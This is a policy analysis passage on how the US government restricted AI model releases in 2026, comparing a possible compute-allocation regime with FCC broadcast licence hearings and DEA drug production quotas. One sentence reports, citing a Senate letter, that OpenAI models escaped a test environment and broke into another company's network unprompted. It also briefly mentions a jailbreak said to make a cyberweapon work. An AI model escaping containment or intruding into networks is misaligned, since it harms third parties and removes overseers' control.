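A court challenge was possible but slow. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after access returned, so the court never ruled on whether the letter was lawful (Spencer Fane, 2026, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Anthropic negotiated instead. Before Lutnick lifted the controls, the company agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government, according to DW. Lutnick's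 letter of 26 June also mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). Another developer couldn't tell from these commitments what it would have to do to get a model back.

On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions, including whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, who could restore access, and on what criteria (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*). In August five senators were still asking what notice an affected company could get, and what chance to rebut or appeal (U.S. Senate, 2026, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*).

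### Licensing or voluntary cooperation?

The government used export controls against Anthropic, then asked OpenAI to delay a model, and later gave OpenAI permission to launch it. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, although no single one created it. OpenAI may have agreed to the delay voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

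The administration argues that the framework is voluntary, as the order states, and that the June letter dealt with a specific threat to national security. Kessler denied that the letter was based on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive and said that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said in remarks quoted by Rozenshtein that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only after the company refused. Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow and exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

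The danger behind the policy is real. The U.S. Senate letter describes a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's network without anyone telling them to. But a serious danger can justify either a compulsory or a voluntary system, so it doesn't show which one the government is running.

Kessler's testimony is stronger evidence that developers have little freedom to refuse the order's procedure. He told the committee that companies now know the Bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow it. A developer that refused might lose its product worldwide within hours.

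Conner slightly overstates the case in calling the June letter a stark contradiction of the order's disclaimer. The disclaimer says only that one section of the order does not authorise licensing. A later section preserves every agency's existing powers and says that the order creates no enforceable rights. The government could therefore use export law without breaching the order, and Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the word "voluntary".

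This amounts to licensing the releases of a few companies, though more loosely than ControlAI and others propose. Nobody needs permission to train a model, and a developer can still release one without asking, at its own risk. The arrangement is also harder to plan around than a formal licence, whose applicants at least know what to submit.

Congress may replace this arrangement with a formal one. The MONITOR Act, one of the bills that Hashim, Irwin and Ford described in early December, would require approval before release, but it was not yet law.

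### Which models the framework covers

The order defines a covered model by its hacking abilities, so it apparently does not cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help design a pathogen. The NSA's threshold is secret, but a developer can ask whether its model meets it. In October, the public still did not know which models were covered or who had access to the framework, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

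The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people on the exemption. Two people familiar with a White House meeting on 4 August similarly told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that officials would not seek tests of open-weight models for now (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

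Open models are less capable than the best closed ones, which may be why officials exempted them. The exemption still raises a safety concern, because Anthropic could switch Fable off, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A compute allowance wouldn't need this exemption, because training an open model also uses compute, and the regulator could set conditions before the weights exist.

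### Documented facts and feared abuses

The review has no published criteria. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. There are also no public criteria for choosing trusted partners.

An unpublished standard may also be one that every company fails. Anthropic said that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. If that is right, officials applying such a standard could act against any developer they chose. Anthropic also said that it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the US government and others. Those tests didn't protect the company. If developers learned that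 cooperating with evaluations did nothing to secure their shares of compute, they would have less reason to cooperate.

In a separate dispute earlier in the year, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that a senior Pentagon official publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar". A court temporarily blocked the Pentagon's sanctions, according to EFF, a civil liberties group that considers them retaliation. When the government imposed the export controls, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company.

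None of this proves that the June letter was retaliation. Lutnick signed it, and he lifted the controls within three weeks. The government also held back OpenAI, which had its own Pentagon contract, though it did so with a request rather than the order it gave Anthropic. Without a published finding, outsiders can't check whether that difference reflected a difference in risk, so even a justified decision looks suspect.

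Chosen organisations got models early. This is sensible because a bank or power company can use a new model to find and repair holes in its own software before attackers get the same model. Early access is also commercially valuable. Accounts differ on who chose OpenAI's partners. The company said it had told the government about their participation, while Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes them as approved by the government.

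Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the big companies have read the framework and that open-source developers were largely left out. This matters less while open models are exempt, but a small company building its first closed frontier model without having seen the rules would be at a real disadvantage.

Conner offers no evidence that the worst abuses he describes have happened, but he argues that secrecy would make them hard to detect. He imagines the administration making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and excluding the Democratic National Committee, or blocking one company's model while clearing the model of a rival in which the president's family has invested. He also worries that officials could secretly demand changes to what models say.

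### Safeguards, and how they would apply to compute

Critics of the June action mostly accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic does too, provided the process is statutory, transparent and based on technical facts. Most of the safeguards they propose could also apply to a regulator that withholds compute, although some would need changes.

The senators want public criteria for imposing and lifting restrictions. Some tests have to stay secret, or developers could train their models to pass them. Tech Policy Press suggests combining classified tests with a public screen based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. A compute regulator could publish its security and reporting rules in full, along with the weight of each evaluation, and keep only the test questions secret. It would have to publish the rules and weights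 early, because developers plan data centres years before they have a model to release.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, which take no money from AI developers, act as outside assessors while agencies keep the final decision. Martijn Rasser, of the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the government to bear the burden of proof and would end any restriction not backed by an independently validated finding. He objects that a competitor's private report set off the June shutdown. That competitor, Amazon, is also a major investor in Anthropic, so its motives were probably mixed. Rivals competing for compute shares would have a clearer motive to report each other's lapses, so the regulator should confirm a lapse before moving any compute. It makes sense for the government to bear the burden of proof when it takes away a share mid-year,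 but an applicant for next year's share should have to show that it meets the conditions.

**Time limits.** Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, then a temporary order, with a written decision within 30 days. Orders would lapse if officials missed the deadline. He thinks 72 hours is enough to check one specific claim against earlier tests of the same model, although the government's main testing centre has only about 30 staff. Users regain access to a model when an order against it lapses, but a developer whose compute share was cut could not recover compute that rivals had already used. The regulator would therefore have to keep withheld units in reserve until any appeal was over.

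In June the government chose between doing nothing and a measure that removed two models worldwide. Rasser instead suggests four levels of response, so that remedies can be proportionate. Compute is easy to divide, so a regulator could match these levels fairly closely by adjusting a developer's share. The last column below is an illustration, not part of his proposal.

| Finding | Rasser's remedy for a model | Possible remedy for a compute share |
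|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | Patch and monitoring | Full share, with a deadline for the patch |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditional release, narrower access, more logging | Next instalment only after the logging works |
| High-risk ability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions and required fixes | Compute for safety work and existing customers, but no new training |
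| Acute national security threat | Emergency order and classified review | Short suspension of the whole share |

Conner wants the law to require disclosure whenever an administration restricts a model. Disclosure would matter even more for compute. Users noticed immediately when Fable disappeared, but if a regulator quietly cut a developer's share by 10 percent, hardly anyone outside the company would know. The regulator could publish every share and the reasons for it, with sensitive security details in a classified annex. Outsiders could then also check whether the government judges every developer by the same standard, which was a concern of the House members.

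Conner and Rasser both want courts to be able to review restrictions. Legion's lawsuit shows that a short restriction can end before a judge rules on it. Lost compute could still matter months later, which would give a court more reason to hear the case. The judge could then order the regulator to replace the lost compute from its reserve. Judges would probably defer to officials on whether a model is dangerous, but judges are better placed to decide whether the regulator gave notice, met its deadlines and followed its published rules.

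Conner also suggests that Congress might be able to override a restriction. That could be a useful check on a president who blocks a model for political reasons, but it seems a bad fit for compute shares. Every company that lost part of its share would lobby for an override, and members from its home state would have a strong reason to help.

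## Broadcast licences awarded by comparative hearing, 1945 to 1993

When several qualified applicants wanted the same frequency, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American radio and television stations, had to hear them all and choose the best. From 1965 it published a list of what it looked for, and losing applicants could challenge its decision in court. The AI companies whose models the US government held back in 2026 had no hearing and no published criteria to meet.

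These comparative hearings are a useful precedent for dividing compute on merit, because the FCC gave away something scarce and valuable according to how it expected the holder to behave. The precedent is also discouraging, because contests dragged on for years, applicants arranged their ownership to score well, and stations that already had a licence nearly always kept it.

### Why the FCC had to compare applicants

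Two nearby stations on one frequency interfere with each other, so licensing one rules out the other. In March 1944 Fetzer Broadcasting applied to build a station in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and its application conflicted with one from Ashbacker Radio. The FCC approved Fetzer's application without a hearing and offered Ashbacker a hearing later. In *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this deprived Ashbacker of the hearing it was legally entitled to, because by the time the FCC heard its case, Ashbacker would have been a newcomer trying to displace an established broadcaster.

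The ruling left open how the FCC should choose, and the Communications Act required only that it serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". In 1949 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews most FCC decisions, held that the FCC also had to weigh every material difference between applicants. The FCC did this by giving each applicant preferences and demerits of varying weight and then judging the overall record, according to *Comparing the Incomparable* (1976), a comment in the University of Chicago Law Review.

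### From application to appeal

An applicant first asked for a permit to build a station, and got the licence after the station was built and tested. The FCC checked that each applicant had the money, technical plans and good character to run a station. If more than one passed, the FCC issued an order listing the questions for the hearing. An administrative law judge then heard evidence and picked a winner. By the late 1960s, losers could appeal to a Review Board, then to the commissioners, and finally to the D.C. Circuit.

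A contest for an FM station in Selbyville, Delaware, went through every stage. Petro (1996), in *A New Trial for Solomon*, traces its course:

- **1987:** The FCC ordered a hearing. Nine applicants had originally wanted the permit.
- **1989:** The judge chose Anchor Broadcasting from the four that remained.
- **1990:** The Review Board chose Galaxy Communications instead.
- **1991:** The commissioners gave the permit back to Anchor.
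- **1992:** The D.C. Circuit told the FCC to answer an argument it had ignored. The FCC replied briefly and stood by Anchor.
- **1993:** After more criticism from the court, the FCC rewrote its reasons and chose Anchor again. In December the court reversed that decision.

Six years after ordering a hearing, the FCC had still not decided who would run a small-town radio station. Petro mentions another contest for a radio licence that lasted more than ten years, during which one applicant died, another divorced, and the number of applicants fell from sixteen to three.

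Hearings were also expensive. By 1969, preparing and presenting an application for a station in a big city could cost as much as $250,000 (more than $2 million at today's prices), according to a trade magazine that the D.C. Circuit cited in *Citizens Communications Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (1971).

### Favouritism in the 1950s

Before 1965 the FCC had no settled list of criteria. When six applicants competed for Channel 5 in Boston in 1954, the FCC compared them on about 13 factors, including the owners' civic activities, their experience and the studio equipment, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Massachusetts Bay Telecasters v. Federal Communications Commission* (1958). The FCC's chairman told a senator in 1956 that it would be inappropriate to rank such factors precisely, because each case depended on its facts. With that many factors and no fixed weights, commissioners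 could justify choosing almost any applicant.

*The Federal Communications Commission and Comparative Broadcast Hearings* (Silberberg, 1969) quotes a 1957 article in which Louis Jaffe, a Harvard law professor, reported widespread rumours in Washington, New York and Boston of political favouritism in television licensing. Some of the rumours came from disgruntled losing applicants, but Jaffe based his criticism on the FCC's decisions, not on the rumours.

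Firmer evidence came in 1958, when a House investigation revealed that a commissioner, Richard Mack, had taken money from a friend who was helping the winning applicant for Miami's Channel 10. Mack resigned. In Boston, WHDH, a radio company owned by the *Herald-Traveler* newspaper, won the licence. The Justice Department alleged that its president had held improper meetings with the FCC's chairman. Because of those charges, WHDH never received a regular three-year licence (Krasnow, Longley and Terry, *The Politics of Broadcast Regulation*, 1982).

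An applicant could approach the commissioners in private after the judge had heard the evidence in public, so formal hearings did not prevent improper influence. They did make it easier to correct, because there was a record to compare with the decision and a court could order the FCC to start again.

### The criteria of 1965

The FCC tried to make its choices more predictable with the 1965 Policy Statement on Comparative Broadcast Hearings, which Kahn reprints in *Documents of American Broadcasting*. It set out two aims, "the best practicable service to the public" and the widest possible spread of control over the mass media. It then listed the criteria and roughly how much each would count.

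| Criterion | What the FCC looked for | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification of control | Few or no interests in other stations or newspapers, especially nearby | Primary |
| Full-time participation by owners | Owners who would manage the station daily, preferably local residents with experience | Substantial |
| Proposed programmes | Large differences showing unusual devotion to public service | Usually not compared |
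| Past broadcast record | Unusually good or unusually poor service at other stations | Substantial, but an average record counted for nothing |
| Efficient use of the frequency | Better engineering | Depended on the case |
| Character | Serious misconduct | Disqualification or a demerit |
| Other factors | Significant evidence that an applicant asked to add | Depended on the case |

Programmes had mattered much more in the 1950s. *Comparing the Incomparable* reports that the winners in a sample of 35 contests between 1952 and 1965 promised an average of 31.5 percent of their airtime to live local broadcasts, but their renewal applications showed that they had delivered 11.8 percent. The FCC was reluctant to take licences away from a whole generation of stations, so applicants risked little by overpromising. The comment interprets the 1965 policy as a move away from predicting programmes and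 towards choosing the right kind of owner.

The FCC called owners' participation in management "integration". It reasoned that owners who worked at a station would notice what the community needed and be on hand to answer for what the station broadcast.

Two FCC commissioners saw problems immediately. Rosel Hyde predicted that applicants would shape themselves to fit the criteria, leaving the FCC to choose between them based on trivial differences. Robert E. Lee pointed out that a winner could sell its station to a buyer who would have lost the hearing.

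The character criterion encouraged applicants to attack each other. The FCC had said it didn't want hearings to become a search for opponents' minor blemishes. But KPMG's *History of the Broadcast License Application Process* (2000), a study for the FCC, found that character disputes generally involved one applicant accusing another of not being fully candid about its finances or plans.

In the Selbyville contest, for example, the judge chose Anchor over Galaxy because the role of a minority owner, which could add to an applicant's credit for integration, outweighed Galaxy's slightly larger coverage and recent local residence. The Review Board reversed the decision because it thought only Galaxy deserved full credit for integration, but the commissioners then sided with the judge.

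Another applicant, Susan Bechtel, proposed a station that would reach 21 percent more people than Anchor's. She got no credit for integration because she planned to hire an experienced manager instead of running the station herself. Neither the judge nor the Review Board had the authority to consider whether the integration policy made sense.

### How stations kept their licences

A broadcast licence lasted no more than three years, and its holder had no legal right to renewal. A challenger could apply for the same frequency when the licence came up for renewal. But Krasnow and colleagues, one of whom was the chief lawyer for the National Association of Broadcasters, report that the FCC nearly always granted uncontested renewals without a hearing. They report that it decided only one contested renewal between 1952 and 1969, in favour of the incumbent.

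The FCC's reasoning went back to a 1951 Baltimore case, in which it found the challenger better on several criteria but renewed the incumbent's licence. *Right to a Comparative Hearing* (1972), a note in the Duke Law Journal, explains that the FCC preferred an existing service to proposed programmes that might never appear.

In January 1969 the FCC seemed to change its mind when it voted three to one against renewing WHDH's authority to run Channel 5 in Boston and gave the frequency to a challenger. WHDH's programmes had been average, which earned it no preference, and it was weaker on diversification of media ownership and integration of ownership with management. By then the case had lasted 15 years and produced over 40,000 pages of record. WHDH gave up the channel in 1972, and its newspaper closed a few months later.

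The FCC insisted that WHDH was unusual because the company had operated mostly under temporary permits and so counted as a new applicant. The industry was still worried, and *Broadcasting* magazine warned that stations worth more than $3 billion were at risk. Senator John Pastore introduced a bill to stop the FCC from considering a challenger unless it had already decided against renewal, and more than a hundred members of the House backed the idea. Citizens' groups fought the bill. One, Black Efforts for Soul in Television, called it "backdoor racism" because it would protect the white owners of existing stations from black applicants.

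With the bill in trouble, the FCC adopted a very similar policy on its own. Under its *Policy Statement Concerning Comparative Hearings Involving Regular Renewal Applicants* (1970), a station that had given "substantial" service without serious deficiencies would keep its licence, however good the challenger was. The hearing would consider the challenger's proposals only if the incumbent failed that test.

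The FCC did this partly because it thought few companies would invest in good service if they could lose their licences despite providing it. An owner who expected to lose either way might spend as little as possible and take a quick profit. The FCC also thought it was risky to replace proven service with an untested promise. To keep stations from exploiting the policy, it refused to count any improvement made after a challenger had applied, and warned that good service in only the last year of a licence would not be enough.

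The D.C. Circuit struck the policy down in June 1971. The Communications Act entitled applicants to a full hearing, and challengers did not get one if the FCC could renew a licence without considering their applications. The policy had also deterred challengers. According to the court, nobody had filed a renewal challenge in the year or more since the FCC announced it. The court still allowed the FCC to give an incumbent's superior record a great deal of weight.

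Incumbents kept winning after that, because the FCC described their records generously. In 1973 it renewed RKO General's television licence in Los Angeles after raising a hearing examiner's rating of the station from "poor" to "average". A judge called the record of Cowles Broadcasting's station in Daytona Beach, Florida, "thoroughly acceptable". In 1976 the commissioners upgraded this to "superior" by four votes to three and renewed the licence. The following year they dropped the word "superior" but kept the renewal.

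The D.C. Circuit overturned the Daytona Beach decision in 1978. The challenger was ahead on diversification, integration and minority participation, and Cowles, the incumbent, had moved its main studio without permission. The FCC had attributed its overall judgment to "administrative feel", which the court found impossible to review. In 1981, 12 years after Cowles applied, the FCC renewed the licence again, arguing that the ownership criteria should count for less at renewal. Glen Robinson, one of the commissioners who dissented in 1976, compared renewal contests to professional wrestling, in which fans know who will win and come to see how it is done.

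Incumbents were more likely to lose a licence for misconduct than for mediocre programmes. In 1980 the FCC refused to renew RKO's television licence in Boston because of its parent company's illegal business activities, although the vote was again four to three. Officials can more easily defend taking away a licence because a company broke the law than because another applicant might do a better job.

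### Owners who existed to score points

By the 1980s integration decided many contests for new stations, and the FCC measured it with a formula. Each owner who would help manage the station earned

score = 10,000 × ownership share × (hours per week ÷ 40)²

and the applicant's total was the sum of its owners' scores. A sole owner who promised to work 40 hours a week scored 10,000, and one who promised 30 hours scored 5,625. The FCC treated a lead of 1,250 points as clear, and no amount of experience or local knowledge could overcome a clear lead.

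The D.C. Circuit's *Susan M. Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission* (1993) shows how odd the results could be. A veteran broadcaster and lifelong resident of the community who planned to work 36 hours a week would score 8,100 and lose the integration preference to a stranger with no experience who promised 40. The veteran would still have lost by promising 37 hours.

Applicants responded much as Hyde had predicted. Petro explains that in the 1980s the FCC stopped counting investors who stayed out of a station's management. One person could then put up all the money while a partner with little capital and no experience earned the whole score by promising to manage the station full time. In an earlier ruling on the Selbyville case, the D.C. Circuit described relatives who knew broadcasting but swore not to help the beginner in the family, and wealthy retirees who promised to move to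 small Delaware resort towns to work at a station.

Winners didn't have to keep to their plans for long. Until 1982, a winner normally had to hold a station for three years before selling it, but the FCC then cut this to one year. An owner who abandoned the plan within that year had to report this on the first anniversary, but apparently faced no penalty unless the original promise had been dishonest. A buyer didn't have to manage the station, so Lee's warning had come true as well.

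Bechtel argued that the preference did not serve the public, and the court agreed. The FCC claimed that owner-managers had better incentives, took more interest in their stations and knew more about their communities. The court replied that any such benefits would last only as long as the owners stayed, and the FCC had never checked how long that was. Bechtel had challenged the FCC to name one winner who had run a station as promised for an appreciable time, and it had not. After 28 years, the FCC had no evidence that the policy had produced any of the claimed benefits. The court also found the FCC's theory implausible, because most American companies don't require their owners to be managers.

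The FCC also defended integration as objective, unlike a judgment about whether a hired manager would be just as good. Its formula was precise, but precision is little help if the formula measures something unimportant. The court held that the preference was arbitrary and therefore unlawful, and ordered the FCC to consider Bechtel's application without it. The FCC could still compare applicants on other grounds.

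### What replaced the hearings

Because so many cases depended on integration, the FCC froze its comparative hearings in early 1994. Petro counts at least 48 stalled hearings, not including cases at other stages. About 80 cases settled during a 90-day period when the FCC lifted its limit on how much one applicant could pay another to withdraw.

In 1992 the FCC proposed a points system that would have given each criterion a fixed number of points, defined exactly how to earn them, and added a tie-breaker. For commercial stations, Congress instead ended competing applications at renewal in 1996, so the FCC now judges an incumbent only on its own record. In 1997 Congress made auctions the normal way to award new commercial licences.

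Noncommercial stations, such as those of universities and religious groups, are exempt from the auctions. Since 2000 the FCC has used points to choose between competing applicants for these stations. An applicant gets three points if it has been established locally for at least two years, and two if it has no other station covering the same area. A statewide educational network can claim two points for being one, instead of the two for having no overlapping station. An applicant gets one or two more points if its signal would reach substantially more people and territory than its rivals'. If applicants tie, the FCC favours the one with the fewest existing stations.

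Most of these points depend on facts that already exist when the applicant files, so an applicant can work out its own score and a rival can check it. For its first four years on air, the winner must also keep the qualities that earned it the points. The system avoids many of the old problems because it does not depend on predicting whether a station's programmes will be good.

### How far the comparison with compute reaches

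The winner of a hearing got the whole frequency and the losers got nothing. Compute is divisible, so a developer that came second on safety could receive almost as much as the one that came first. Tiny differences would then matter less, unless a share had to be large enough for a frontier training run. If an allowance covered three such runs and five developers each wanted one, two would lose almost as completely as the losers in Selbyville did.

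Delay would do more damage with compute shares than with broadcast licences. The Selbyville judge took about two years to make the first decision, and an annual share would have expired by then. *Ashbacker* interpreted a statute, so Congress could write a compute law that doesn't promise every applicant a joint hearing. But it might not be able to eliminate hearings altogether, because some lower courts have also based the right on constitutional due process, according to *Right to a Comparative Hearing*. A short written procedure, with all applications due on the same date, might be enough.

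Some safety practices should be easier to judge than good broadcasting. The FCC never settled what good service was, and constitutional protection of free speech made it wary of judging programmes. Inspecting a developer's security raises neither problem. Judging whether an evaluation has ruled out a dangerous ability is more like the FCC's task, and may be harder because a developer's work is less public than a television station's programmes.

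Easy verification would not be enough to ensure that developers keep their promises, as the broken programme promises show. Anyone could count hours of local broadcasting, and the stations' own renewal applications showed that they had delivered little more than a third of what they promised. The FCC renewed their licences anyway. Its main penalty was to take away the whole licence, which it seldom did because the loss could destroy a business. Officials who could reduce a developer's compute share slightly would have less reason to hesitate.

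Yearly review would help only if officials acted on what they found. In 1965 the FCC gave WLBT, a television station in Jackson, Mississippi, a one-year licence after viewers accused it of racial discrimination in its programmes. The FCC attached strict conditions and said the station could use the year to prove it was willing to serve the whole community. The D.C. Circuit reversed the decision in 1966, calling it a "pious hope", because the station had denied wrongdoing and there was no evidence that it would change. A developer with poor security could similarly get one provisional share after another.

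The WLBT ruling also let representatives of the public take part in renewal cases, which had previously been open only to other broadcasters complaining of economic harm or interference. This seems worth copying, because an outside safety group, unlike a rival developer, would not be competing for the compute.

The FCC's argument for favouring incumbents is fairly strong when applied to safety. Three years of keeping model weights secure is better evidence than a newcomer's plan to do so, and a developer will spend less on security if it expects to lose its share to whoever writes the best plan. But the same argument nearly closed broadcasting to newcomers. The 1971 ruling suggests a compromise in which only a superior record counts heavily, though this requires a regulator willing to judge some incumbents' records merely average. The regulator would also have to change the FCC's policy of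 refusing to credit late improvements, because it wants developers to fix security holes even when a rival's complaint prompted the repair.

Developers would change to meet safety criteria, and often that would be good. Rewarding tight control over model weights, for example, should lead more developers to adopt it. But integration was a poor criterion because it was only a proxy for good service and was easy to fake. Requiring a full-time safety director or a minimum number of safety staff could have the same problems. A large company might also apply through a small affiliate with a spotless record and then use the affiliate's compute, much as silent investors in broadcast applicants put forward a managing partner. To prevent this, a regulator could assess everyone who pays for or uses the compute, and apply the same conditions to anyone who later acquires the share.

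The body allocating compute should also check whether its criteria work, which the FCC failed to do for 28 years. Each year it could compare developers' earlier safety assessments with later thefts and escapes of their models and other incidents. Serious incidents may be too rare to reveal much, so it would probably also need data on near misses and staged break-ins.

Defenders of comparative hearings valued things that an auction or a fixed formula can lose. Most of the FCC's members told the Senate in 1969 that the threat of a challenger was important in pushing poor stations to improve. Black Efforts for Soul in Television saw contested renewals as a chance for black applicants to show that they could run a station better than its white owners. The hearings also produced written reasons that a court could test, which allowed Bechtel, an applicant for a single small station, to get a national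 policy struck down. In June 2026, Anthropic had no comparable written reasons to challenge in court.

Critics can fairly reply that the threat of losing a licence was a weak incentive, because challengers hardly ever won. For a similar threat to improve safety, a compute regulator would sometimes have to move compute from a careless established developer to a more careful newcomer, soon enough for the newcomer to use it.

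## Production quotas for controlled drugs in the United States

The US government caps how much morphine, oxycodone and amphetamine the country may make each year and divides each drug's total among manufacturers, who must all meet security rules. The FCC, by contrast, gave the whole frequency to the winner of a hearing. Congress created the quota system in 1970, and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law enforcement agency in the Justice Department, has run it since 1973. Official reviews have found serious faults in how the DEA sets the totals, how it divides them and how it polices the companies.

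### From a treaty to one factory's quota

Under the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, a 1961 United Nations treaty, each country sends an international board yearly estimates of the opioids and other narcotics it needs for medicine and science. Each country agrees to keep its production and imports within those estimates, but largely decides how to do so. In *Bound by Quota*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Wosińska and Graham (2026) note that Canada and the United Kingdom put health authorities in charge and rely more on rules for prescribing and dispensing than on national production quotas.

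The treaty's limits start from each country's estimate of its own needs. Limits would be harder to set under a compute treaty, because its purpose would be to give countries less than they want.

US law is stricter than the treaty requires, and also covers stimulants such as amphetamine, which come under a different treaty. The quota statute, the U.S. Code's *Production quotas for controlled substances* (2021), requires a total for each drug that meets the country's medical, scientific and industrial needs, plus exports and reserve stocks. There are three kinds of quota:

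- The **aggregate production quota** is the national maximum for one substance, in kilograms.
- A **manufacturing quota** is the amount one factory may make. Together, these quotas cannot exceed the national total.
- A **procurement quota** is the amount a company may buy to turn into tablets or injections. DEA created this kind by regulation.

One medicine can require several quotas. The painkiller hydromorphone is made from oripavine, which is also a controlled substance. The company that makes hydromorphone needs a procurement quota for oripavine and a manufacturing quota for hydromorphone, and the company that presses the tablets needs a procurement quota too. If DEA issues any of these quotas late, the tablets may be late. Wosińska and Graham put the number of factory-level quota decisions at about 4,000 a year before DEA began splitting quotas by purpose in 2023.

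DEA bases the size of a manufacturing quota mostly on business facts. The statute lists the company's sales, the national sales trend, the company's stocks and production cycle, the supply of raw materials, and emergencies such as strikes and fires. A new manufacturer's quota depends on what the company can reasonably expect to need. Security isn't listed, although DEA may consider "other factors".

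### Security decides who gets a quota at all

A manufacturer can't get a quota without a DEA registration. To get one and keep it, the company has to satisfy four main kinds of condition:

- **Controls against diversion.** Diversion is the leakage of legally made drugs into illegal use. DEA inspects a manufacturer before registering it, and its manual calls for another inspection at least every three years.
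- **Physical security.** The company must store the most tightly controlled drugs in safes, vaults or similarly secure areas.
- **Records.** It must account for what it makes, buys, holds and sells, and report this to DEA.
- **Incident reports.** It must report a theft or loss in writing within one business day of discovering it. It must also report suspicious orders, such as unusually large ones.

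DEA can respond to minor breaches with a letter of admonition and to more serious ones with a written agreement. For the worst, it can start proceedings to revoke the company's registration, or suspend it immediately if there is an imminent danger to the public. A company that loses its registration also loses its quota. Otherwise, a security lapse doesn't normally affect how much a company may make, and exceeding the security requirements doesn't earn it a larger quota.

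A manufacturer's conduct affects its quota in a few ways. The clearest example is a limit on stocks, which is easy to apply because it needs only arithmetic, and which also reduces how much can be stolen. A manufacturer that ships an average of 1,000 kilograms a year may generally hold 400 kilograms in stock. If it holds more than 550, DEA's rules automatically suspend any additional quota until the stock falls, though DEA can waive this during a shortage.

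DEA has also held back quota in response to abuse of a drug after its sale, rather than poor security at a factory. In the early 2000s, as abuse of the painkiller OxyContin spread, the agency gave its maker, Purdue Pharma, less oxycodone than the company had requested.

Since 2018 the law has required a similar deduction for five opioids, including oxycodone and fentanyl. DEA estimates how much of each drug is diverted nationally, using signs such as patients who visit several doctors or pay in cash, and reduces the quotas accordingly. The deduction lowers the national total, so it doesn't distinguish careful manufacturers from careless ones. Similarly, if a compute regulator cut the whole country's allowance after each serious incident, every developer would share the loss, and none would have much more reason to prevent its own incidents.

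### Oxycodone, 2002 to 2018

The most damaging criticism of the quotas is that they were too generous during the opioid epidemic. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that DEA raised the national oxycodone quota from 34,482 kilograms in 2002 to 153,750 in 2013, an increase of 346 percent. Opioid overdose deaths rose throughout that period. DEA made only small cuts from 2014 until 2017, when it reduced the quota by more than a quarter to 101,500 kilograms, followed by a further cut to 95,692 in 2018.

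A cap that follows demand will rise even when the demand comes from addicted patients or from clinics that sell prescriptions to almost anyone. DEA already had the power to consider "any relevant factor" when setting quotas, so it could have acted much sooner. In 2003 it had told auditors that it was hard to set a quota that supplied patients without feeding abuse. The figures don't show how many deaths a lower quota would have prevented. Wosińska and Graham credit prosecutions of corrupt clinics and limits on prescribing, not quotas, with bringing the prescription drugs under control.

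The review found that DEA also made poor use of the reports it received. Its database of suspicious orders held reports from only eight of roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors. The others had sent theirs to field offices, and DEA couldn't find those reports when the inspectors asked for them. Compulsory incident reporting by AI developers would be of little use if the reports never reached the officials who decide on shares.

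Enforcement weakened as well. DEA issued 59 immediate suspension orders in fiscal year 2011 and five in 2015. The number fell partly because a large operation against Florida clinics and pharmacies ended, and a judge's criticism of DEA's evidence in 2012 may have made its lawyers more cautious. A company or doctor that lost a registration could apply for a new one the next day, and DEA then had to prove its case again. A DEA lawyer said that the field office in one such case was "worn out" after spending years on the original revocation. A compute regulator could avoid this by setting a minimum period before a developer may reapply and requiring the developer to prove that it has fixed the problem.

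### Late decisions

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the opposite failure, too little supply. GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2015) counted 168 shortages of medicines containing controlled substances between January 2001 and June 2013, lasting nearly a year on average. DEA missed its own deadlines for quota decisions every year from 2001 to 2014 and blamed a lack of staff. GAO estimated that 44 percent of records in DEA's quota system had errors in 2011, the first year of electronic applications, and that 10 percent did in 2012. DEA had no written procedures for managing the quota process.

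Some manufacturers told GAO that late quotas had caused or worsened their shortages. DEA replied that GAO had not shown that DEA's management of quotas caused the shortages. This objection is fair for shortages overall, since many involved drugs with a single manufacturer, and a problem at one factory can stop supply whatever the quota is. But it doesn't excuse DEA for missing its deadlines for 14 years.

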